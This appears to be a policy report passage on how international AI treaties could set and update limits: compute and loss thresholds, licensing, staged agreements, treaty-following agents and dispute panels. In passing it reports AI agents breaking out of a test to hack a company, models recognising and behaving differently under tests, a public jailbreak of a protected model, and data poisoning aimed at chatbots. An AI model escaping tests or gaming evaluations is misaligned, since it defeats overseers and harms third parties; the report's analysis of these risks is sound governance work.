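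A single score doesn't show which tasks a model is good at, though. Claude models did better than the scale predicted on a programming test and worse on one that used images. A model with a modest overall score could still be unusually good at designing viruses, and an agreement about pathogens would have to cover it. Scores on the newest and hardest tests are also the least certain, and a limit would depend on those scores.

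In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested another measure, pretraining loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before its developer teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Researchers often convert loss into "perplexity". A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

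A limit on pretraining loss would be a conditional prohibition. It would age more slowly than a cap on compute, because a better pretraining algorithm lowers the loss even when it uses less compute. But the measurement doesn't cover the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. A company could stop pretraining at the agreed loss and then use reinforcement learning to make its model better at hacking or biology. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit.

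Neither loss nor compute captures the main worry about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. A limit on the amount of research done by AI systems would stay relevant as algorithms improved. But when METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it found much of the evidence ambiguous.

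### Duties that freeze old tests

A duty can go out of date as badly as a ban if it names a particular test. According to Ho and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 and o3 could probably already answer WinoGrande, an older benchmark of common-sense reasoning, almost perfectly. If a treaty had required developers to report their WinoGrande scores, they could still comply every year, but the reports would contain almost no information. The biological weapons reports, whose forms date from 2011, have a similar problem.

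Drafters can avoid this by requiring developers to test "to the current standard". The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does something similar for pollution from ships. Each country must make its ships follow rules at least as strict as the "generally accepted international rules and standards", which governments mostly write at the International Maritime Organization. When those rules change, the duty changes too, without an amendment to the convention.

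This works because shipping has an established body that writes detailed standards. AI has no equivalent body. In practice, the standard for testing a frontier model is largely whatever the leading companies do, so a duty to meet that standard could become less demanding if they all cut their testing at once.

California has tried a version of this approach with a law that requires companies to design and disclose their own risk management, while officials check their disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues that a law that mainly produces evidence is a reasonable first step, because a government may entrench ineffective rules if it acts too early and may leave people exposed if it waits.

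California's AI safety law still needed revision after about a year. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the attack serious enough for the law's reporting duty to apply. Although the duty did not depend on an outdated test, most of the law's definition of a reportable incident concerns death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, and an autonomous hack that hurts nobody may fit none of these.

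The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations the state published in November for strengthening the law. Under these recommendations, the state would set minimum standards itself, require outside testing throughout development, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. Officials could choose the cap later and change it as they learned more, which makes sense when nobody yet knows where it should be. A legislature can give an agency such a power fairly easily, but governments are much more reluctant to give one to an international body.

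| How drafters write the rule | Example | How it goes out of date | What somebody must keep updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Dangerous models fall below the line, and harmless ones may rise above it | The number |
| By purpose or capability | No model that helps novices make pathogens | The wording lasts, but models outgrow the tests or learn to recognise them | The tests, and decisions about unclear cases |
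| By procedure | Test every frontier model to the current standard | The standard stops improving, or the definitions miss new kinds of harm | The standard and the definitions |

### Changing the numbers

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has one of the fastest updating procedures in any global treaty. Its parties can "adjust" the limits on any chemical the protocol already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. An adjustment binds every party, even one that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. To add a new chemical, however, the parties must amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it.

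The parties used both procedures at their June 1990 meeting in London. They used an adjustment to replace a planned 50% cut in CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, with a complete phase-out by 2000, and an amendment to add other chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride. The adjustment took effect in March 1991 and the amendment in August 1992. A second adjustment in 1992 moved the CFC deadline for industrialised countries from 2000 to 1996.

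MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, uses a method between these two, called tacit acceptance. After governments adopt a technical change, it takes effect in no less than 16 months unless a third of the parties object, or parties with half the world's shipping tonnage do. After the tanker *Erika* broke up off France in December 1999, governments used this procedure to speed up the retirement of single-hulled tankers. They adopted the change in April 2001, and it took effect in September 2002.

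These procedures are fast for treaties, but AI progress might still be too fast for them. The table shows how much a compute threshold would weaken between the day governments adopted a new number and the day it took effect. It leaves out the time they would spend negotiating that number.

| Procedure | Delay after adoption | Weakening at threefold a year | Weakening at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
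| Montreal adjustment of 1990 | 8 months | 2 times | 3 times |
| Tacit acceptance under MARPOL | 16 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| Montreal amendment of 1990 | 25 months | 10 times | 44 times |

An eight-month delay is tolerable because negotiators could set the new threshold low enough to allow for it. A delay of two years or more would make a compute threshold nearly useless at the faster rate. Scher and colleagues allow their thresholds to be changed after the agreement takes effect, but their Executive Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could keep an outdated limit in place by refusing to agree.

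Negotiators could also write the reductions into the treaty itself, with the cap falling by two-thirds each year unless the parties voted to stop it. A government that wanted a looser cap would then have to persuade the others rather than just delay them. But after five years, a cap of 10²⁴ would be about 4 × 10²¹, which 16 chips could reach in three days. Inspectors who can find a large data centre would have little chance of finding every cluster that small, so the parties couldn't verify compliance even if a faster procedure kept the cap accurate.

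The Montreal Protocol also had advantages that AI lacks. A few companies made most CFCs, and they were developing substitutes they could sell instead. No company has a substitute for frontier AI that would earn as much while staying within a strict cap. Expert panels also reviewed the science and the available alternatives at least every four years, which gave governments a shared basis for each decision. In practice the parties adopted their adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows how a major power would react to being outvoted.

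### Framework conventions

Governments that can't yet agree on limits sometimes begin with a framework convention. This treaty sets general aims and creates institutions, and later agreements called protocols add the detailed rules. Legal researchers José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas have examined this design as a model for AI. It lets governments start cooperating before they agree on how large the danger is, and they can add a protocol for a new problem without changing the existing agreements.

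The method worked best in the ozone agreements. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries mainly to research and cooperation and set no limits on chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added limits two years later, as evidence accumulated about the Antarctic ozone hole.

A framework treaty makes it easier to add rules, but only once governments want them, and the process can be slow. Governments adopted the framework convention on climate change in 1992 and its first protocol with binding targets, the Kyoto Protocol, in 1997. Kyoto took effect only in 2005, without the United States, and its targets did not apply to China. The talks on autonomous weapons also take place under a treaty designed to have protocols added, but that has not made the military powers more willing to write one.

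Finke thinks the ozone sequence would be too slow for AI, because ozone loss was gradual while AI capabilities grow exponentially. Finke would therefore reverse it, putting a binding limit on compute in the first agreement and leaving the parties to decide later when to relax it. This is safer if the danger is close, but governments would have to accept the most demanding part first, when they know least about it. The Vienna Convention attracted signatures partly because it required so little of them.

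### Technologies that nobody has invented yet

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. At the time, these defences used radars to guide interceptor rockets. The drafters expected other methods, so they defined an ABM system by its function, countering strategic missiles in flight, and said it "currently" consisted of interceptors, launchers and radars. In an additional statement, the two governments agreed to discuss specific limits if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared.

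The clause became important when President Reagan wanted to build lasers and other weapons in space that could destroy missiles. The treaty banned the development and testing of space-based ABM systems. In 1985 Reagan's officials argued that this ban covered only the technologies of 1972, and that the additional statement merely stopped either side from deploying newer ones before the two had discussed them. Most of the treaty's American negotiators and many senators disagreed, and Congress refused to fund tests that the older interpretation prohibited. The Clinton administration formally returned to that interpretation in 1993.

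The treaty's broad definition of an ABM system helped restrain a technology that hardly existed when governments signed it. Its weak part was the promise to discuss limits later, which left room to argue that new systems were legal to develop until the discussion ended. An AI agreement could close that gap by stating that any new way of making general-purpose AI more capable is banned until the parties decide otherwise. Scher and colleagues more cautiously propose research restrictions that start with certain kinds of machine learning and could expand to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to ASI.

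The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, after giving the required notice, although the treaty's definition still fitted the weapons. The American government no longer thought the bargain served its interests. As Finke recounts, President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and "rogue" states.

### What the European Union's amendment shows

The European Union changed both the bans and the duties in its AI Act in 2026. The European Commission proposed the amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment added a ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Companies had to comply from 2 December, a little over four months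 later.

The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of those duties would have begun on 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment took effect. They now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

This is some evidence that a narrow ban is quicker to implement than a broad set of duties. A company can stop offering an app without waiting for anyone, but it needs technical standards and qualified assessors to show that it has properly managed the risks of hiring software, and Europe's standards were behind schedule. Similarly, the original Act's first bans applied after six months, while most high-risk duties were due after two years.

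But the two cases also differ politically. Hardly anyone defends nudification apps, while many European companies and governments feared that the high-risk duties would make it harder to compete with American and Chinese firms. A ban on something profitable might have been delayed too.

The Act also uses a numerical threshold flexibly. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, but a developer can try to show that its model doesn't. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. It can change the threshold to account for better algorithms, unless the European Parliament or the national governments object. A treaty could copy this design, using a threshold to identify which developers must explain themselves first and letting officials correct any mistakes that result.

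Europe's experience is useful for comparing kinds of rule, but it is a much weaker guide to how soon rival states would agree to revise a treaty. A qualified majority of EU governments can amend the Act with the Parliament's agreement. A government that voted against the change must still obey it, and the Commission can take a disobedient government to court. No international body has such powers over the United States or China.

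### When should a limit loosen?

Some rules should become less strict over time. A limit may turn out to be lower than safety requires, or researchers may learn to control systems that once seemed too dangerous. Biologists relaxed their restrictions on recombinant DNA after tests reassured them. The Montreal Protocol also has an exemption that allowed countries to keep making small amounts of CFCs for asthma inhalers after the general phase-out.

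Finke examined how arms control and environmental treaties end, including START, the ABM Treaty, the NPT and the Paris Agreement. None of them sets conditions for ending once its purpose has been achieved. Most instead have a clause that lets parties leave early. START's clause resembled the NPT's clause on "extraordinary events", but it required six months' notice. The Washington Naval Treaty didn't require a reason, but it required two years' notice and had to stay in force until the end of 1936.

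Finke proposes four criteria for deciding when to raise a cap on training compute. A condition should be accurate, meaning that governments meet it only when the risk really has fallen. It should be easy to verify, should leave governments enough sovereignty that they don't break the treaty to escape it, and should have worked in earlier agreements. Finke puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verification and precedent. The most accurate conditions tend to be the hardest to verify:

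| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy, in Finke's view | Ease of verification, in Finke's view | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race as soon as it arrives |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Calm under a strict limit says little about stronger models, and somebody could stage an incident |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | The project might become more powerful than its members |
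| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts disagree about how much is enough |

Of the possible conditions for relaxing a limit, progress in safety best matches the reason for having one, but tests of that progress can be falsely reassuring. Finke describes a case in which testers spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. None of them got it to answer all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. The first result would have badly misled any government that relaxed a limit because of it.

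Finke recommends a five-year limit because nobody can yet write reliable conditions for relaxing it. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties still disagreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

The plan has a practical appeal because governments may accept a temporary limit when they would refuse a permanent one. Its weakness is that AI would keep improving under a fixed compute cap, as Finke acknowledges, and the cap would quickly become less restrictive. If efficiency improved threefold a year, five years of progress would weaken the cap 243 times, so a limit of 10²⁴ would then allow what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. At sixfold a year, the cap would weaken nearly 8,000 times. Unless the parties lowered the cap during those five years,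 it could weaken this much while they were still discussing when to relax it.

The five-year term also favours any government that wants the limit to end, because that government can refuse an extension. Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement that could last for decades, and warn that a pause of about five years might not be long enough. Under their proposal, a government that wanted the restrictions lifted would have to persuade the others.

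Finke would also let a party leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The figure comes from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly buys enough chips to catch up. Developers have built a large AI data centre in as little as four months, so a member that gave notice when the outsider began building could resume its own work before the outsider was ready. Most notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau were longer than four months.

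The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal so that the remaining parties have time to respond. A shorter period would better protect a member from being overtaken by an outsider. Four months may be reasonable if the main threat is an outsider with a few thousand chips, but it looks too short if the country giving notice is the United States or China, since either could begin a forbidden training run the day after its obligations ended.

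## How can one agreement combine bans and duties?

The two-tier approach to autonomous weapons bans some weapons and attaches duties to others, but the AI proposals below mostly apply both bans and duties to the same model at different times. Each proposal therefore has to specify what triggers a restriction, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, and what rule applies until they decide. The proposals tend to be clear about the trigger but much vaguer about the interim rule.

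### Licensing

Under a licensing system, nobody may carry out an activity until a regulator permits it. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, sketch a version in which each country would issue three kinds of licence:

- A model licence would cover training above a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. The company would describe its methods, data and hardware in advance, and the company or an outside tester would assess the risks.
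- A company licence would depend on secure computer systems and a record of following the rules.
- A data centre licence would cover sites with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would have to account for their chips, report customers who train frontier models, and refuse to serve unlicensed companies.

Much of the enforcement would come from the data centre licence, because a company that ignored the regulator would struggle to rent enough chips. The licence would be less effective against a company that already owned its data centres.

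If the regulator reaches no decision, the training run stays illegal, so the developer has a strong reason to produce evidence quickly. But it is unclear what evidence should be enough. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two opposing answers. Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that a model is safe, ideally by showing how it reaches its conclusions, though they accept that nobody can yet do this. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger. Righetti suggests starting from a result that would persuade almost anyone, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon, and working back to a practical test.

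Nuclear regulators can put a number on the risk they accept. American regulators aim for a reactor to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model, and Britain's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. A licence that required proof of safety would therefore be almost impossible to get.

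### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which development would stay legal until government AI safety institutes found an unacceptable risk. Several duties would apply once a model crossed a compute threshold. The institutes would test it at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make sure that the model's development paused.

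The institutes would set and revise the threshold. Earlier proposals give them little guidance because they differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's treaty to 10²⁵ FLOP in a proposal by the campaign group PauseAI.

The proposal is ambiguous about whether a developer must stop when the institutes are unsure about a model's risk. In one sentence, the institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", which suggests that the developer must stop. In the next, governments must act if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that the work could continue. The proposal also has no rule for a disagreement between institutes.

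Such disagreements might be rare because the institutes may have to accept each other's results. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The drawback is that pausing an American model would then depend mostly on an American agency. China had no official national institute when they wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

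### Staged agreements

Governments could also begin with transparency and add restrictions as trust grew. Scher and colleagues outline six stages, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation":

1. The American and Chinese leaders renounce some uses of AI, promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. The two governments exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems, including the location and capacity of data centres, and announce large training runs in advance.
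3. They negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect, including the halt.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment and the other problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence.
6. The world puts their solutions into practice and builds superintelligence.

The order makes practical sense because inspectors would try out their methods in the third stage, before anyone's security depended on them. But no date or event triggers the move from one stage to the next. Governments have to negotiate each move, and if they can't agree, the current stage continues. If that happens before the fourth stage, companies can keep training larger models.

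### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would check whether a country had put international standards, such as the three licences, into law and could enforce them. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell AI chips to those countries.

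The idea comes partly from aviation. China's civil aviation law, for example, recognises foreign airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them meet the International Civil Aviation Organization's minimum standards. The organisation also helps countries that fall short. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

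National regulators would inspect their own companies, so foreign officials would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. This is probably the plan's greatest attraction for the United States and China, but it makes the inspections somewhat less credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared international inspections to those of an elevator company, and doubted that people would trust a notice from the building's owner as much. Smaller countries could ask the new organisation to inspect companies for them.

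In a stronger version, a country would have to write the trade limits into its own law before it could be certified. Governments often hesitate to punish a violator because each would rather let others bear the burden. Under this version, the penalty would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review of international treaties, which found that most had failed to produce their intended effects and that treaties enforced through trade and finance did best. They also warn that if a major market left the stronger system, others might follow until it collapsed.

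Other governments seem unlikely to shut out the United States or China, since they would lose access to most of the best models. The threat of exclusion would work better against smaller countries that might otherwise offer developers a refuge. Border enforcement would also be difficult, because a customs officer can ask for an aircraft's papers but can't tell which AI model helped design a car. The plan also covers only civilian AI.

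| Design | What triggers the restriction | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A plan to train above the threshold | The national regulator | Training stays illegal |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | A finding of unacceptable risk | AI safety institutes, with governments enforcing the pause | Unclear |
| Staged agreement | A deal to enter the next stage | Governments, led by the United States and China | The current stage continues |
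| Country certification | Weak national rules or poor enforcement | The certifying organisation | An applicant stays uncertified, while a certified country probably keeps its status |

### Treaty-following AI

All these designs rely on people to notice a breach and respond. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments also build compliance into their AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent would follow its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a named treaty.

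Suppose an official told an agent to test a new training method. The agent would search the treaty for rules that might apply and work out what they could plausibly mean. If the text was unclear, it might consult the rulings of a treaty tribunal. It would then estimate the chance that the experiment would breach the treaty, and refuse if that chance exceeded the legal risk the treaty allowed.

Because AI agents can read very long documents, governments could write far more detailed treaties, with separate rules for individual data centres or limits that take effect automatically when stated conditions are met. These limits would not need a vote, but someone would still have to determine that the conditions had been met.

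The article answers several objections that concern the legal text:

- Agents might exploit a loophole by reasoning that treaties bind states and not software. The parties could close it by naming the agents in the treaty and accepting responsibility for what they do. The article argues that existing law already allows this, because a state has effective control over agents that it instructs and can switch off.
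- Each side's agents might favour the reading of a vague term that suited their own government. The parties could write special rules of interpretation or create a tribunal, and tolerate small differences.
- A government might plant false evidence online about how states had applied the treaty. In 2025 researchers found that a pro-Russian network was publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence chatbots. Agents could be limited to authenticated records.
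- Agents might inherit the biases of the company or government that built them. The parties could publish the instructions they give their agents, but would then have to verify that the agents in use had received those instructions.

A harder problem is that an agent's stated reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that language models could describe the correct way to identify unwritten international law, but then ignored it and relied on unsuitable sources such as reports by non-profits. The article replies that governments could test the agents on many cases until they trusted the answers. People also look for consistency in human judges, because they cannot read judges' minds. Such testing is less convincing for systems that may behave differently when they recognise a test. The article acknowledges that this problem has not been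 solved and considers current agents too unreliable for the scheme.

The proposal also concentrates on agents that states deploy, so governments would need national laws to extend the duty to private developers. A country would soon notice if another government's agents failed to deliver promised benefits, but if those agents automated AI research inside a closed network, in breach of a ban, other governments might not find out for a long time.

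### An example: AI that automates AI research

Three linked clauses on automated research show how much depends on the details. Suppose the United States, China and other countries agreed the following, with figures chosen purely for illustration:

- **Report.** Some AI systems run experiments without a person approving each one. When such a system uses more than 5% of a company's research computing, the company's government must tell the treaty body within 14 days.
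- **Test.** Within 60 days of the date when the report was due, accredited testers must give the system 100 research tasks, each of which would take a skilled person about a week.
- **Ban.** If the system can complete at least half of such tasks, the company may not use it for research on training general-purpose AI.

A panel would settle disputes. The United States and China would each appoint three members, and a decision would need four votes.

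#### The report is late

A company's system passes 5% on 1 March. Its government should report this by 15 March but doesn't until 14 April. The company's computing records can prove the delay if somebody has a reason to look at them.

The testers must still finish by 14 May because the 60 days run from the date the report was due. If the period had started when the report arrived, submitting it 30 days late would have given the company 30 more days of automated research. Another government that became suspicious on 1 April could ask for an explanation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the accused government would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and explain itself by 6 April.

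#### The test is disputed

The system completes 46 tasks, and its developer says it has passed. A rival government complains that the testers gave the system poor software. The testers repeat the test with better software and 100 new tasks, and the system completes 55.

For a score of 46, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 100) ≈ 0.098

or about 10 points either way. The margin for 55 is almost the same, so the difference between the scores could be chance. The burden of proof then matters more than the limit of 50. If the developer must show that the whole margin lies below 50, the system can score no more than 40. If the accuser must show that the whole margin lies above 50, the system has to score at least 60. To reduce the margin to 3 points, the testers would need about 1,070 tasks.

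The treaty should also fix the number of repeat tests in advance. A system that could complete 46% of such tasks would score 50 or more in about a quarter of tests. Over three tests, it would have a better than even chance of doing so at least once. A rival that could keep demanding repeats would probably get the result it wanted. In this case, though, there is a good argument for giving more weight to the score of 55, because the company could use the better software too.

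#### The panel is deadlocked

The dispute reaches the panel on 13 June. Two weeks later, the panel's members split three to three. The system has been doing automated research for 118 days.

If the treaty allows the research to continue until four members vote to stop it, the developer's government can protect the company through its three appointees. If the research must stop until four members approve it, the rival's appointees can block a harmless system indefinitely. Existing texts differ on which side a deadlock favors. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the Executive Council's consensus for a challenge inspection, which protects the accused when the council is deadlocked. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to block it, so a deadlock helps the accuser.

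The parties could limit the damage from baseless complaints and from governments that refuse to vote. The company would stop using the system for the disputed research but could keep selling it to customers. A seventh panel member, drawn by lot from a list both sides approved when they signed, would then decide within 14 days. A baseless complaint would interrupt that work for at most two weeks, and a government could not keep a dangerous project going just by refusing to vote. These rules would not help if the government ignored the decision.

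### What could go wrong

Whoever judges whether conditions have been met will come under pressure. If a few test questions could stop a project worth billions of dollars, the company and its government would have a strong incentive to influence the testers. Political bodies also relax their own conditions, as members of the chemical weapons treaty did when they restored Syria's rights early. Trager and colleagues expect AI to be harder to govern than aviation or nuclear power in this respect, because the major powers have less in common.

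Even an unconditional ban needs judges, since somebody must decide whether a particular missile or model falls under it. Adding conditions means they must decide more often. Drafters can help by fixing the test, how many times it is repeated and how ties are broken before anyone knows which company will need these rules. They can also divide the votes among different interests. The Forest Stewardship Council, which sets forestry standards, gives equal voting power to its environmental, social and economic members. That may prevent an industry from capturing the organisation, but it would do little to restrain a great power that could threaten to leave.

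Staged agreements have a different weakness, in that they may never get past an early stage. Governments have exchanged voluntary reports on biology since the 1980s and still have no inspections. The ozone agreements are a more hopeful precedent, since binding limits followed two years after the first convention. Drafters could make progress more likely by writing the later stages into the original treaty and having them take effect on set dates unless the parties vote to stop them. But a government opposed to the last stage might then refuse to join at all. A treaty that stalled early could still leave something useful, such as a register of chips, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

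A system may also cross a threshold before anybody measures it. Drafters can allow for this by setting the limit lower:

*limit* = *danger level* − *monthly improvement* × *months of delay*

If a score of 70 would be dangerous and a decision takes four months, the limit should be 50 when systems improve by 5 points a month and 30 when they improve by 10. The lower limit would catch many more harmless systems. Testing during development, as Scholefield and colleagues propose, would shorten the delay.

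The formula is least reliable for automated research, because a system that speeds up AI research also increases the monthly improvement. Negotiators could not know the right figure when they signed. It would be safer to freeze the system's share of research computing from the day it passed 5% until the testers and the panel had finished. The freeze would slow some harmless research, and it would work only if the company noticed that the share had passed 5%.
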